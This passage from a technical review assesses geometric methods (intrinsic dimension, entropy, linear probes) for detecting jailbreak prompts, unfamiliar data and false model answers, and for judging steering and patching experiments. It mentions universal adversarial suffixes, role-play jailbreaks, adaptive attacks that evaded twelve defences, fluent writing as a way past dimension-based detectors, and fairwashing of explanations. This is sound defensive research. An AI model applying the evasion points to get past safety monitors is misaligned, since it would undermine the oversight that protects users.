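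The average PromptLID was 3.5 for harmless prompts and 19.5 for adversarial ones. At these values, a prompt's nearer neighbours lie on average at 78% and 95% of the distance to its k-th neighbour. As with images, distance from the data can raise the estimate by itself. PromptLID may therefore mostly measure how unlike the reference prompts a prompt is, and a plain distance might distinguish adversarial prompts just as well. Yung and colleagues did not compare PromptLID with a plain distance.

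TextCurv is meant to capture sudden changes of meaning between neighbouring words. For two consecutive word vectors u and v at an angle θ, it is

TextCurv = θ / (1/|u| + 1/|v|).

The detector averages TextCurv over the prompt at each of two convolutional layers. TextCurv may be a useful measurement, but it isn't the curvature of a manifold. In ordinary geometry, curvature is the change in a path's direction divided by the distance travelled. TextCurv instead uses the angle between two words' positions as seen from the origin, which can be large even on a straight path. The points (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 2) lie on a straight line, yet the angles between successive points, seen from the origin, are 45 and about 18 degrees. TextCurv also doubles when every vector doubles in length, whereas doubling the size of a curve halves its curvature. Yung and colleagues chose the inverse lengths because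 they hypothesised that longer vectors carry more meaning.

With RoBERTa, average TextCurv was about 40% higher for adversarial prompts in the first convolutional layer and 37% higher in the second. In the word vectors, before the network processed them, it was only about 10% higher.

A small neural network combines PromptLID with the two TextCurv averages. On 1,200 harmless and 1,319 adversarial prompts, it caught every adversarial prompt and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the harmless ones. PromptLID alone was 95.8% accurate, compared with 78% for TextCurv from either layer.

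### Whether CurvaLID recognises attacks or datasets

The choice of prompts makes these results less impressive. The harmless prompts came from four collections and the adversarial ones from four others, so a detector could classify every prompt correctly just by identifying its collection. The network that supplies the measurements had been trained specifically to tell collections apart.

Two of the adversarial collections are especially easy to recognise. For one, Yung and colleagues optimised a single universal suffix for 349 harmful requests, so a detector only has to learn that suffix. The other, MathAttack, contains school-style maths problems altered to make models answer wrongly. These aren't jailbreaks, and the harmless prompts didn't include the unaltered problems.

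Prompt length could also help distinguish jailbreaks from harmless prompts. Half the harmless prompts had fewer than 106 characters, or about 20 words, while role-play jailbreaks often run to hundreds of words. When Yung and colleagues removed the shorter half of the harmless prompts, accuracy stayed about the same, at 99.0%. This is a weak check, because a prompt just over 106 characters is still short.

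In one of their more informative tests, they trained the detector on two of the harmless collections and tested it on the other two. It still caught every adversarial prompt, but the false alarm rate rose from 1.6% to 5.9%. That would be a serious problem in practice. If 1,000 prompts in a million were jailbreaks, a detector with this false alarm rate would raise nearly 59,000 false alarms, and fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct.

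The CurvaLID paper also tested two replacements for the final classifier that learn only from harmless prompts. One caught 84% of adversarial prompts and flagged 4.7% of harmless ones, and the other caught 90% and flagged 9%. These results are probably the fairest estimate of how CurvaLID would do against unfamiliar attacks, though the harmless prompts came from familiar collections.

Yung and colleagues also tried two simpler uses of dimension, and neither worked. The local dimension around individual words averaged about 10 for most collections, harmless or not, because the nearest neighbours were mostly punctuation and words like "the". The dimension of all the words in a prompt taken together mainly reflected the prompt's length, with a correlation of 0.92.

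### The dimension of a single prompt

Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, had more success with the words of a single prompt and the activations of larger models. They treated each prompt as a cloud of points, one per token, and estimated the cloud's dimension at every layer with Gride, using each point's second and fourth nearest neighbours. They studied Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B and OPT 6.7B on 2,244 texts, each cut to 1,024 tokens so that length couldn't affect the comparison.

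The dimension peaked in the early to middle layers, and shuffling the tokens raised the peak. Cheng and colleagues had found that shuffling lowered it, but they measured a different set of points, the last token from each of many texts. The tokens of a coherent passage share a subject, so they vary in fewer directions than the same tokens in random order. Between passages, however, differences in meaning add variation, and shuffling removes some of it.

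In a separate test, less drastic damage also raised the dimension. Replacing 10% of the words with random ones raised it visibly, and the rise usually levelled off once 40% to 60% of the words were random. The dimension therefore seems to depend on how coherent a text is.

It also follows average surprisal. In all four models, texts that the model found harder to predict tended to have a higher dimension. In OPT, the rank correlation was about 0.7. Viswanathan and colleagues explain this through the last layer, where the model turns each token's vector into scores for every possible next token, then turns the scores into probabilities. If the vectors vary in more directions, the scores do too, and the predictions may be spread over more tokens. They illustrate this with a toy model. If K tokens compete and every way of dividing the probability among them is equally likely, the expected entropy,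 a measure of the model's uncertainty, is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K ≈ ln K − 0.42.

Doubling the number of competing tokens therefore adds about 0.7 to the entropy. Real predictions don't follow this model closely. In Llama, the entropy had a correlation of 0.6 with the logarithm of the scores' dimension. Around layer 20, dimension correlated negatively with the entropy of that layer's intermediate predictions (about −0.5), and the researchers don't explain why.

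### Dimension against entropy

Viswanathan and colleagues then trained a logistic regression to detect malicious prompts from their dimension at each layer of Llama 3 8B. They compared this with a probe that uses the entropy of each layer's next-token predictions, averaged over the prompt. The Tuned Lens, a set of small trained maps, produces these predictions from the layer's activations.

They used three public datasets, which they call MALICIOUS, JAILBREAK and ATTACK, and kept only prompts of 500 to 1,000 tokens. Half the prompts in each were harmless, so random guessing would be 50% accurate.

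| Dataset | ShieldGemma | Llama Guard 3 | Entropy probe | Dimension probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MALICIOUS | 58% | 64% | 96% | 94% |
| JAILBREAK | 52% | 53% | 65% | 92% |
| ATTACK | 67% | 80% | 98% | 90% |

Both probes easily beat ShieldGemma and Llama Guard, two language models trained to recognise unsafe content. But each probe had trained on 80% of the dataset its test prompts came from, while the guard models had to apply general rules to unfamiliar data. In the ATTACK dataset, the harmless half was text from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, papers and code. A detector can separate jailbreaks from such text because only the jailbreaks are addressed to a chatbot.

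The comparison with entropy is more useful, because both probes had the same advantages. The entropy probe was slightly better on MALICIOUS and clearly better on ATTACK. The JAILBREAK row shows a large advantage for dimension, but in a second set of results, on shorter prompts (100 to 500 tokens) from the same dataset, the entropy probe scored 88% to 98% and the dimension probe only 59% to 68%. The paper's text also gives the entropy probe's score as 90% to 95%, which doesn't match the 65% in the table. Until someone resolves the conflict, the JAILBREAK row is poor evidence for either method.

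The entropy probe outperformed the dimension probe in every comparison on prompts shorter than 500 tokens, across all three datasets. The dimension probe did better in the two comparisons at 500 to 600 tokens, by 5 and 9 percentage points. A dimension estimate needs many tokens, and many real prompts have fewer than 100.

Length alone doesn't explain the dimension probe's success. When Viswanathan and colleagues grouped prompts into bands only 100 tokens wide, the probe still scored 79% to 91% on MALICIOUS below 500 tokens and about 89% on ATTACK. It also transferred fairly well between datasets when trained on MALICIOUS or ATTACK. The probe is therefore measuring some other difference between the prompts, but it may be style or predictability.

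They describe dimension and entropy as complementary, but they report no test of whether a classifier trained on both does better on new datasets than one trained on entropy alone. They also don't compare the dimension probe with a linear probe on the activations, which would take less computation because it needs no distances between tokens.

### Other geometric signals

Other methods separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts without estimating a dimension. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, look for a small number of patterns that many prompts share. At each layer, they arrange the activations in a three-way table X, indexed by prompt n, token position t and activation j, and approximate it as

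X(n, t, j) ≈ Σ aᵣ(n) · bᵣ(t) · cᵣ(j), where the sum runs over r = 1, …, 20.

Each of the 20 patterns combines a profile over token positions with a profile over activations, and aᵣ(n) is the strength of pattern r in prompt n. A simple classifier using each prompt's 20 strengths separated jailbreaks from harmless prompts well in all eight models tested, which had 2.8 to 8 billion parameters. The number 20 was chosen in advance, so it isn't an estimate of intrinsic dimension.

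The separation doesn't show that jailbreaks lie off the manifold, either. Recipes and legal contracts are also easy to tell apart, and both are ordinary text. Kadali and Papalexakis learned the patterns from both jailbreak and ordinary prompts, so their result shows that the two kinds contain the shared patterns in different amounts. The separation was already clear in early layers, which they take as a sign that the model registers adversarial intent early. Differences in vocabulary and formatting, which are also available at that stage, would be a simpler explanation.

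They also tried to stop jailbreaks by skipping any layer where the classifier gave a jailbreak probability above 0.7. They used a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its safety training removed, so that any improvement would come from their method. The model produced no harmful answer to 78 of 100 jailbreaks and still answered 94 of 100 harmless prompts properly. However, they counted incoherent or broken-off output as a successful defence, and they don't report how many of the 100 jailbreaks worked without the intervention. Most of the 22 failures were role-play prompts. The tests included no machine-optimised suffixes.

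*Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (2026) describes two detectors that look for particular directions in the activations. JBShield flags a prompt when directions for toxic content and for jailbreak manipulation are both active, and HiddenDetect measures how similar the activations are to those for refusal phrases. Both methods rely on the meaning of a few known directions, and neither uses the number of directions in which the data vary.

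Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, use geometry to predict which models are easy to jailbreak, rather than to detect jailbreak prompts. They sent the same prompts to 82 models from 24 providers, converted the responses into vectors and placed models with similar responses close together in an eight-dimensional space. They then predicted a new model's susceptibility from that of its neighbours. When they combined this method with the jailbreak success rate on the same prompts, 50 prompts were enough, compared with 2,622 in a full evaluation, to identify the most susceptible quarter of models with an average precision of 0.94. Guessing gives about 0.25.

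Geometry helped most when there were very few prompts. With 50 prompts, the combined method gave 84% of its weight to the observed success rate. Using harmless prompts to place the models was about as useful as using a typical category of harmful ones. The method can't determine whether a particular prompt is a jailbreak, so it can complement a detector but not replace it.

### What plain probes show about the tests

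A linear probe on a model's activations is the obvious alternative to a dimension-based detector, but the usual tests can overstate its accuracy. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained such probes on 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts. On Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset from training and tested on it. Across four models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, the drop was 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

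The cause seems to be the shortcut that CurvaLID's test also allowed. A separate classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, and 11 of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts. Standard methods for preventing classifiers from using such shortcuts didn't close the gap.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found a much larger drop with less varied training data. They trained each probe on one malicious and one harmless dataset, and accuracy was above 98% on new prompts from the same sources. On two other malicious datasets, the probes caught 0% to 43% of prompts. Results for two large models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, were no better than those for small models.

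They also compared the probes with a naive Bayes classifier that only counts words and short phrases. Its accuracy on the original datasets ranged from 84% to 100% and was usually above 95%. Since word counts do this well, high accuracy on such data is weak evidence that a detector has found anything geometric.

These results don't show that dimension-based detectors fail in the same way. A list of dimensions contains much less information about a prompt's source than thousands of activations do, which could make shortcuts harder to learn. But CurvaLID raises more false alarms on unseen harmless collections, which suggests that some shortcuts remain, and nobody has run a test as broad as Fomin's on a dimension-based method.

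### Harmless oddities, fluent attacks and informed attackers

Most prompts that are far from the usual data are harmless. A user may write in a rare dialect, paste in a damaged file or ask for a nonsense poem. Since shuffling and random words raise the dimension of a prompt, a detector that relies on high dimension would probably flag some of these harmless prompts. Yung and colleagues tested a mild case by misspelling one word in every sentence of their harmless prompts, and CurvaLID's false alarm rate stayed at about 1.5%. Nobody seems to have tested dimension-based detectors on much stranger harmless text.

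Plain probes do badly on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Wang and colleagues rewrote malicious prompts to make the content innocent while barely changing the wording, for example by replacing a bomb with bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the rewritten prompts. When the researchers paraphrased the innocent versions, the probes mostly classified them correctly, so the phrasing had caused the errors. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a computer process. The pairs of malicious and innocent prompts would make a good test for dimension-based detectors, because the prompts in each pair differ in harmfulness but hardly at all in form.

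Fluent attacks are the hardest case for any method that depends on predictability. CurvaLID detected all the prompts from several attacks that produce readable text, including one based on persuasion, but the adversarial and harmless prompts again came from different sources. A harder test would compare persuasive harmful requests with equally persuasive harmless ones.

None of the studies of CurvaLID, the dimension probe or the low-rank patterns tested attackers who know the detector and try to evade it. The local-dimension detector for images looked strong until researchers designed attacks against it. Fomin reports that Nasr and colleagues (2025) got past twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection (instructions hidden in the data a model reads) by adapting their attacks to each one. Attackers facing a perplexity filter already have a reason to write fluently, and the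 link between dimension and surprisal suggests that fluent writing would also help them evade a dimension-based detector.

Published tests of dimension-based detection have also covered only small open-weight models. Viswanathan and colleagues detected malicious prompts with Llama 3 8B, and Yung and colleagues tested their defence on Vicuna 7B. Work on plain probes has gone further. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) cites a study by Kramár and colleagues on building production-ready probes for Google's Gemini. Helm and colleagues included closed models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but these models are no longer current, and the method doesn't classify prompts. Only a closed model's developer can measure a prompt's dimension inside it, because the calculation needs the model's activations.

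## Unfamiliar data and altered activations

Models also fail when no one is attacking them. An image model may receive a kind of picture it never trained on, and a language model may answer a question on a topic that its training barely covered. Researchers can also create unfamiliar conditions for a model by changing its activations to study or control it.

### Why a model of photographs prefers house numbers

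A generative model can assign higher densities to unfamiliar images than to images like its training data, even though it should do the reverse, so density alone can fail to detect unfamiliar images. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, trained a normalizing flow on CIFAR-10 photographs and compared its densities for new photographs with those for SVHN house numbers. The AUC was 0.063, so a random photograph had a higher density than a random house number only about 6% of the time. A diffusion model had an AUC of 0.064. However, a flow trained on house numbers separated them from photographs with an AUC of 0.987.

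The models also never generate house numbers, even though they assign them a high density. This is possible because density is probability per unit of volume, so a region with a very high density can have almost no probability if its volume is small enough. Kamkari and colleagues argue that this happens when the unfamiliar data have a lower local dimension than the training data.

They illustrate the idea with a model that has learned two distant Gaussian clusters in three dimensions. Suppose the first, which stands for the training data, is a sheet with standard deviations of 1, 1 and 0.001, and has 99% of the probability. The second is a thread with standard deviations of 1, 0.001 and 0.001, and has the other 1%. The density at the centre of a cluster is its probability divided by the product of its standard deviations and a constant, (2π)^(3/2) or about 15.75:

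sheet: 0.99 / (15.75 × 0.001) ≈ 63

thread: 0.01 / (15.75 × 0.000001) ≈ 635

The thread has ten times the density of the sheet, but only one sample in a hundred comes from the thread. This gap between density and probability grows quickly with the number of missing dimensions. If house numbers had ten fewer dimensions than photographs and were ten times thinner in each missing direction, the model could give both the same density and still produce only about one house number for every ten billion photographs.

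This also explains why the problem occurs in only one direction. Unfamiliar data with more dimensions than the training data take up more volume, so if the model assigned them high density, their total probability would be large and the model would generate such images.

The geometry shows that a model can give images a high density and still never generate them, but it doesn't explain why a model trained only on photographs gives house numbers a high density. To explain this, Kamkari and colleagues draw on earlier work by Kirichenko and colleagues, who found that flows respond mostly to relations between neighbouring pixels. House numbers share many of these relations with photographs. Kamkari and colleagues suspect that diffusion models behave similarly.

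### A detector with two thresholds

Kamkari and colleagues built a detector based on this explanation. It flags an image if its density is low, or if its density is high but its local dimension is low. Neighbour-based estimators don't work here because an unfamiliar image has no neighbours in the training data, so the team estimated the dimension from the generative model itself. For flows, they counted the directions in which a small change to the model's input noise noticeably changes the image. For diffusion models, they adapted the normal-bundle method because they had not yet developed FLIPD.

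| Training data | Unfamiliar data | Flow, density only | Flow, with dimension | Diffusion, density only | Diffusion, with dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA (faces) | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

The improvement on SVHN and MNIST is large, but the detector is still poor at telling faces from CIFAR-10 photographs. The scores with dimension are also somewhat inflated. For each false alarm rate, Kamkari and colleagues used the pair of thresholds that detected the most unfamiliar images, which a user couldn't find without examples of the unfamiliar data. Choosing the best pair also meant that adding the second threshold could never lower the score.

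Properties other than dimension may also work. An earlier method, which corrects the density using the size of the compressed image file, scored 0.835 on house numbers and 0.939 on MNIST with the same flows. But it did worse than density alone where density already worked, falling to 0.771 for a flow trained on house numbers and tested on photographs. Kamkari and colleagues acknowledge that their diffusion-based estimates differ greatly from those of established estimators. They suggest that the detector still works because it uses only how the estimates rank images, which is consistent with the synthetic-data tests of rankings and absolute values.

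### Entropy as an alternative explanation

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, explain the same puzzle through entropy, which measures how widely a distribution is spread. Let P be the distribution of the training data, Q that of the unfamiliar data, and M the model. The average log density that M gives to P, minus the average it gives to Q, is

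KL(Q‖M) − KL(P‖M) + H(Q) − H(P),

where H is entropy and KL measures how badly the model fits each distribution. If the unfamiliar data have much lower entropy than the training data, the whole expression can be negative even when the model fits its training data well.

The two explanations overlap, because losing a dimension lowers entropy. In the example above, the thread's entropy is lower than the sheet's by ln 1,000, or 6.9. But entropy can also fall without a change in dimension. For example, halving the contrast of every CIFAR-10 image lowers the entropy by 3,072 × ln 2, or about 2,130. Low-contrast photographs would therefore help test which property matters more.

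Kim and Yoon showed that adding faint noise to only the house numbers reversed the failure. When the noise had a standard deviation above about 0.01, the AUC was close to 1. They present this as evidence for the entropy account, since noise raises entropy. The geometric account predicts the same result, because noise pushes an image off a thin set and the density falls steeply away from that set.

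In practice, it isn't known in advance which images should have noise added, so Kim and Yoon's method adds more noise to images that look less like the training data, according to a classifier already trained on ImageNet, and then calculates the density. Its AUC was 0.992 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.983 against CelebA. But the similarity score alone did slightly better, at 0.995 and 0.989. Replacing each image with pure noise of the chosen strength worked about as well, so in these tests the density mostly reflected how much noise the method had added. Density helped when Kim and Yoon deliberately made the similarity score unreliable, raising the AUC from 0.76 to 0.82 in one case. They didn't compare their method with the two-threshold detector.

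### Better features and a different question

Other researchers have calculated density from features instead of pixels. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, trained a diffusion model on the features that an existing image network computes for ImageNet pictures. The choice of features affected the results far more than the method of measuring how unusual they were. With features from DINOv2, the diffusion model had an average AUC of 0.932 over four unfamiliar datasets, and the distance to the nearest training features had one of 0.931. With features from another network, MAE, the diffusion model's average was only 0.638.

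Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that density is the wrong quantity for detecting unfamiliar data. Deciding whether an image comes from a different source requires comparing its probability under that source with its probability under the training data, and a model of the training data gives only the second. In their one-dimensional example, familiar data follow a normal distribution centred at 0 and unfamiliar data follow one centred at 2. The model that fits the familiar data best is centred at 0, but a model centred far below 0 detects the unfamiliar data better. In tests on real images, flows that fitted faces better weren't consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 photographs as unfamiliar.

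Unfamiliar inputs can produce features similar to those of the training data. In one experiment, a classifier trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs much the same features as cats, and a standard distance-based detector had an AUC of 0.537 on the dogs, where 0.5 is chance. The dogs were out of distribution but lay close to the training data in the network's representation, so a method for detecting off-manifold inputs has little to detect.

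Knowing how many directions the features vary in wouldn't tell us which ones help detect unfamiliar data. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions that best separated ImageNet from one unfamiliar dataset, detection of that dataset improved, but detection of others got worse. The useful directions depend on the unfamiliar data, which nobody has in advance.

The likelihood puzzle seems to be much rarer outside images. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested flows on 47 tabular datasets. The flows' average AUC was 0.858, the best of 14 methods. The researchers attribute the puzzle's rarity to most of these datasets having fewer than 100 columns, and to the columns being less strongly related than neighbouring pixels. This fits the geometric explanation, because there are fewer directions in which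 unfamiliar data could be thinner. However, they count a failure only if most other methods do clearly better, so a dataset on which every method fails doesn't count.

### Local dimension and false answers

In *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*, Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024) used local dimension to predict whether a language model's answer was true. They reasoned that a true answer resembles ordinary human text, while a false one mixes the human-written question with something the model invented. They expected this mixture to vary in more directions, giving false answers a higher local dimension.

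One study tested Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters on 2,000 questions from each of four question-answering datasets. For each answer, it took the activation at the last token in a middle layer and estimated the local dimension from the 500 nearest neighbours. It used both the maximum likelihood estimator (MLE) and GeoMLE, a version that corrects for curvature. GeoMLE was better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, with an average AUC of 0.746 for the smaller model and 0.764 for the larger one. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, scored 0.694 and 0.736. GeoMLE's advantage was smaller when the prompt included five example answers, and on one dataset semantic entropy then did slightly better with the larger model.

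The estimate may have little to do with local geometry. Five hundred neighbours are a quarter of the dataset, and detection kept improving as the number of neighbours approached the dataset's full size. An estimate over that range mainly reflects where an answer lies relative to all the others. As with adversarial images and jailbreak prompts, a plain distance might work just as well, but the baselines didn't include one.

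The labels are another weakness. Yin and colleagues counted an answer as true if it shared enough wording with the reference answer, as measured by ROUGE-L, though they report similar results with other criteria. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that ROUGE labels often disagree with human judgement and can make detectors look better than they are. That study didn't test Yin and colleagues' method, but it tested effective rank, a related linear measure of dimension. With Llama 3.1 8B, effective rank's AUC fell from 0.765 under ROUGE labels to 0.638 when another language model judged the answers. The study also found that answer length alone often worked as well as more elaborate methods.

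A later direct test was much less favourable. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors on five question-answering datasets, using a language model to judge any answer that didn't exactly match the reference. The table gives average AUCs.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Local dimension (Yin and colleagues) | 0.530 | 0.558 |
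| Semantic entropy | 0.531 | 0.656 |
| Trained classifier, layer with the highest dimension | 0.684 | 0.807 |
| Trained classifier, first lasting peak in dimension | 0.725 | 0.853 |
| Trained classifier, layer with the lowest validation loss | 0.725 | 0.846 |

Local dimension was barely better than guessing. This may be partly because Llama often kept writing after it had answered, so the last token carried little information about the answer. Wang and colleagues found that cutting each answer after its first sentence improved every method's results. But local dimension also did poorly with Mistral, which usually stopped by itself.

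Dimension was more useful for choosing which layer to examine. Wang and colleagues' rule picks the layer where the estimates first peak, unless they then climb steadily to a higher value over the next seven layers. A small classifier trained on that layer did about as well as one trained on a layer chosen by validation loss, and choosing the layer took about 10 seconds instead of 30. On summaries, the rule did better than validation loss, with AUCs of 0.608 and 0.771 against 0.591 and 0.712. The dimension estimate only helps to choose the layer, much as it did in the earlier work on layers and abstraction, and the classifier still has to learn to recognise false answers from labelled examples.

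Trained classifiers can also learn the wrong feature. *PARALLAX* (2026) points out that GPT-4 could see the reference answer when it wrote the answers in MedHallu, a medical benchmark. A direction that separates true from false answers in MedHallu may therefore capture only how closely an answer matches the reference's wording.

*Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2026) links hallucinations in generated images to an inflated local dimension. Its measure of instability adds up the squared strengths of the directions in which the output varies, so it can also rise when the output varies more strongly in the same number of directions. In the house-number case, by contrast, a low dimension is the warning. How to interpret a high or low value therefore depends on the kind of failure a detector is meant to find.

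### Accuracy on shifted data

There is little direct evidence on whether dimension predicts accuracy under distribution shift, and the closest results disagree about the direction of the effect. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on a broad collection of instructions and tested checkpoints on two question-answering datasets. The average local dimension tended to rise during training, and when it dipped, accuracy dipped too. In *Less is More*, by contrast, falls in average local dimension tended to come before improvements. Both findings may be right, since the first study used a middle layer and the second mostly the last one. But a user can't tell from them whether a rise in dimension predicts better or worse results.

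A correlation between intrinsic dimension and ordinary test accuracy is also not enough to show that dimension is useful for predicting performance on shifted data. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) found that networks with higher accuracy on familiar data also tend to have higher accuracy on shifted data, so any measure that tracks test accuracy will probably track accuracy on shifted data too. To be useful, dimension would have to predict which of two networks with equal test accuracy performs better on shifted data.

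Even a perfect correlation across networks couldn't predict which inputs a network will get wrong. If one network has a last-layer dimension of 12 and another has 25, those numbers could help someone choose between the networks, but each number is the same for every image its network sees. Predicting individual errors requires a local estimate that differs between inputs, and Wang and colleagues' results show that such an estimate can be a weak predictor.

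### Activations that no input produces

Researchers often change activations directly to find out what those activations do. In steering, they add a vector to a layer's activations, usually the difference between the average activations for two sets of prompts, such as polite and rude ones. In patching, they replace some activations from one input with those from another and see how the output changes. Either method can put the network into a state that no input would produce.

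Whether a steering vector moves an activation off the manifold can depend on the input and on the vector's strength. For example, suppose a layer's activations lie on a circle of radius 1, with polite text at (1, 0) and rude text at (0, 1). The steering vector from polite to rude is (−1, 1). Adding it to the polite point gives the rude point, which is on the circle. Adding it to a slightly less polite point at (0.87, 0.5) gives (−0.13, 1.5), about half a radius outside the circle. Doubling the vector's strength moves even the original polite point to (−1, 2), more than twice as far from the centre as any real activation.

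Patching has a similar problem when it replaces only part of the activations. If a researcher takes the first coordinate from the rude point and keeps the second from the polite one, the result is (0, 0), the centre of the circle. Replacing everything in the layer avoids this, because the network then continues as if it had received the other input. However, replacing the whole layer can't show which part of it mattered.

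Detecting the problem requires comparing the steered activations with natural ones. Estimating the dimension of the steered activations alone wouldn't reveal it, because adding the same vector to every activation leaves the distances between them unchanged. An estimator such as TwoNN or the MLE therefore returns the same value at that layer as before steering.

Steering can make a model worse at unrelated tasks. O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, strengthened a feature linked to refusal in Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini. The model resisted more jailbreaks, but its performance on general benchmarks fell. The cause may be unnatural activations, or the feature may do more than control refusal, in which case even a natural change to it would have side effects.

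### When patching finds the wrong mechanism

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching a direction can change a model's behaviour in the expected way even though the model doesn't normally use that direction. Suppose a layer has three coordinates. The first, a, is 1 for one kind of input and −1 for the other, but later layers ignore it. The second, b, is always 0 on real inputs, but later layers would respond to it if it changed. The third carries the information that the model uses.

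Patching a alone has no effect on the output, and neither does patching b alone, because b is 0 for both inputs. Patching the diagonal direction, halfway between a and b, from an input with a = 1 into one with a = −1 moves the point (−1, 0) to (0, 1). Coordinate b is now 1, which never happens naturally, and the output changes. The patch has used a difference in a to switch on a dormant pathway through b, but a researcher could easily conclude that the diagonal direction carries the information.

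This is the same problem of unused directions, but here a researcher changes the activations instead of an attacker. Makelov and colleagues found such cases in language models, both in factual recall and in a task where the model has to work out who received something. They also describe a case where patching a direction gave a sound result, supported by separate evidence about how the model worked. Wu and colleagues (2024) replied that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because some reasonable explanations would also meet it. They also argued that the examples partly reflect how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches.

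*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant et al., 2025) found that common interventions often move activations away from their natural distribution. It distinguishes harmless departures, which don't affect later layers' computations, from pernicious ones, which activate hidden pathways. In the example above, a departure along *a* would be harmless and one along *b* pernicious. Distance from the natural activations therefore isn't enough to show whether an experiment has gone wrong, because a large shift may do nothing, while a small one in a sensitive direction can change the output completely.

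To reduce the risk, they add a penalty when training an intervention, which keeps the altered activations close to natural ones that should have the same meaning. The penalty makes pernicious departures less likely but can't rule them out. It also requires natural examples of the intended state, which may not exist for the rare behaviours that safety researchers most want to study.

### Explanations that depend on unused directions

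The same freedom affects explanations of a model's decisions. A common kind uses the score's gradient to show how strongly each pixel influences the score. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders et al., 2020) proved that someone can change a classifier so that its answers on the data stay the same but its explanations are very different.

If the manifold is flat, someone can alter a gradient-based explanation by adding to the score a function that is zero everywhere on the manifold but slopes steeply away from it. The scores of images in the data stay the same, and so does test accuracy, but the gradient changes in every direction off the manifold. With 3,072 pixel values and an intrinsic dimension of 26, there are 3,046 such directions. Someone who wants the explanation to look like an arbitrary picture can therefore match all but about 26/3,072 of the picture's squared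 length, which is less than 1%. A lender could use this method to hide a model's reliance on a protected characteristic.

This problem can arise without deliberate manipulation, because the weights that training leaves alone also contribute to the gradient. To address it, Anders and colleagues estimate the directions along the manifold and keep only the part of the explanation that lies in them. This makes explanations harder to manipulate, but how well it works depends on the estimate of the manifold. It also removes the off-manifold part of the gradient, which some users need. That part is irrelevant to why the model classified an ordinary photograph as it did, but it is what an attacker would exploit.

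### What steering can show about safety

If steering makes a model produce harmful output, the experiment shows that some internal state leads to that output, but not that any prompt can create that state. This matters less if the concern is that someone with access to the weights will steer the model, because steering is then the threat itself. If the concern is ordinary use, the researcher also needs to find a natural input that has the same effect.

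Negative results are just as limited. If steering a model towards deception produces no deception, the vector may only have made the model work badly. Similarly, a detector trained on steered activations can score well by detecting the added vector, and then miss a model that reaches the same behaviour without steering.

Researchers can make steering experiments more convincing by starting with weak steering that keeps activations within their natural spread. They can also add a random vector of the same length as the steering vector, to see whether any large disturbance has the same effect. This control is incomplete, because most random directions may be harmless while the chosen one happens to activate a dormant pathway. A more direct test is to check whether the chosen direction also predicts the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts that differ in the property of interest.
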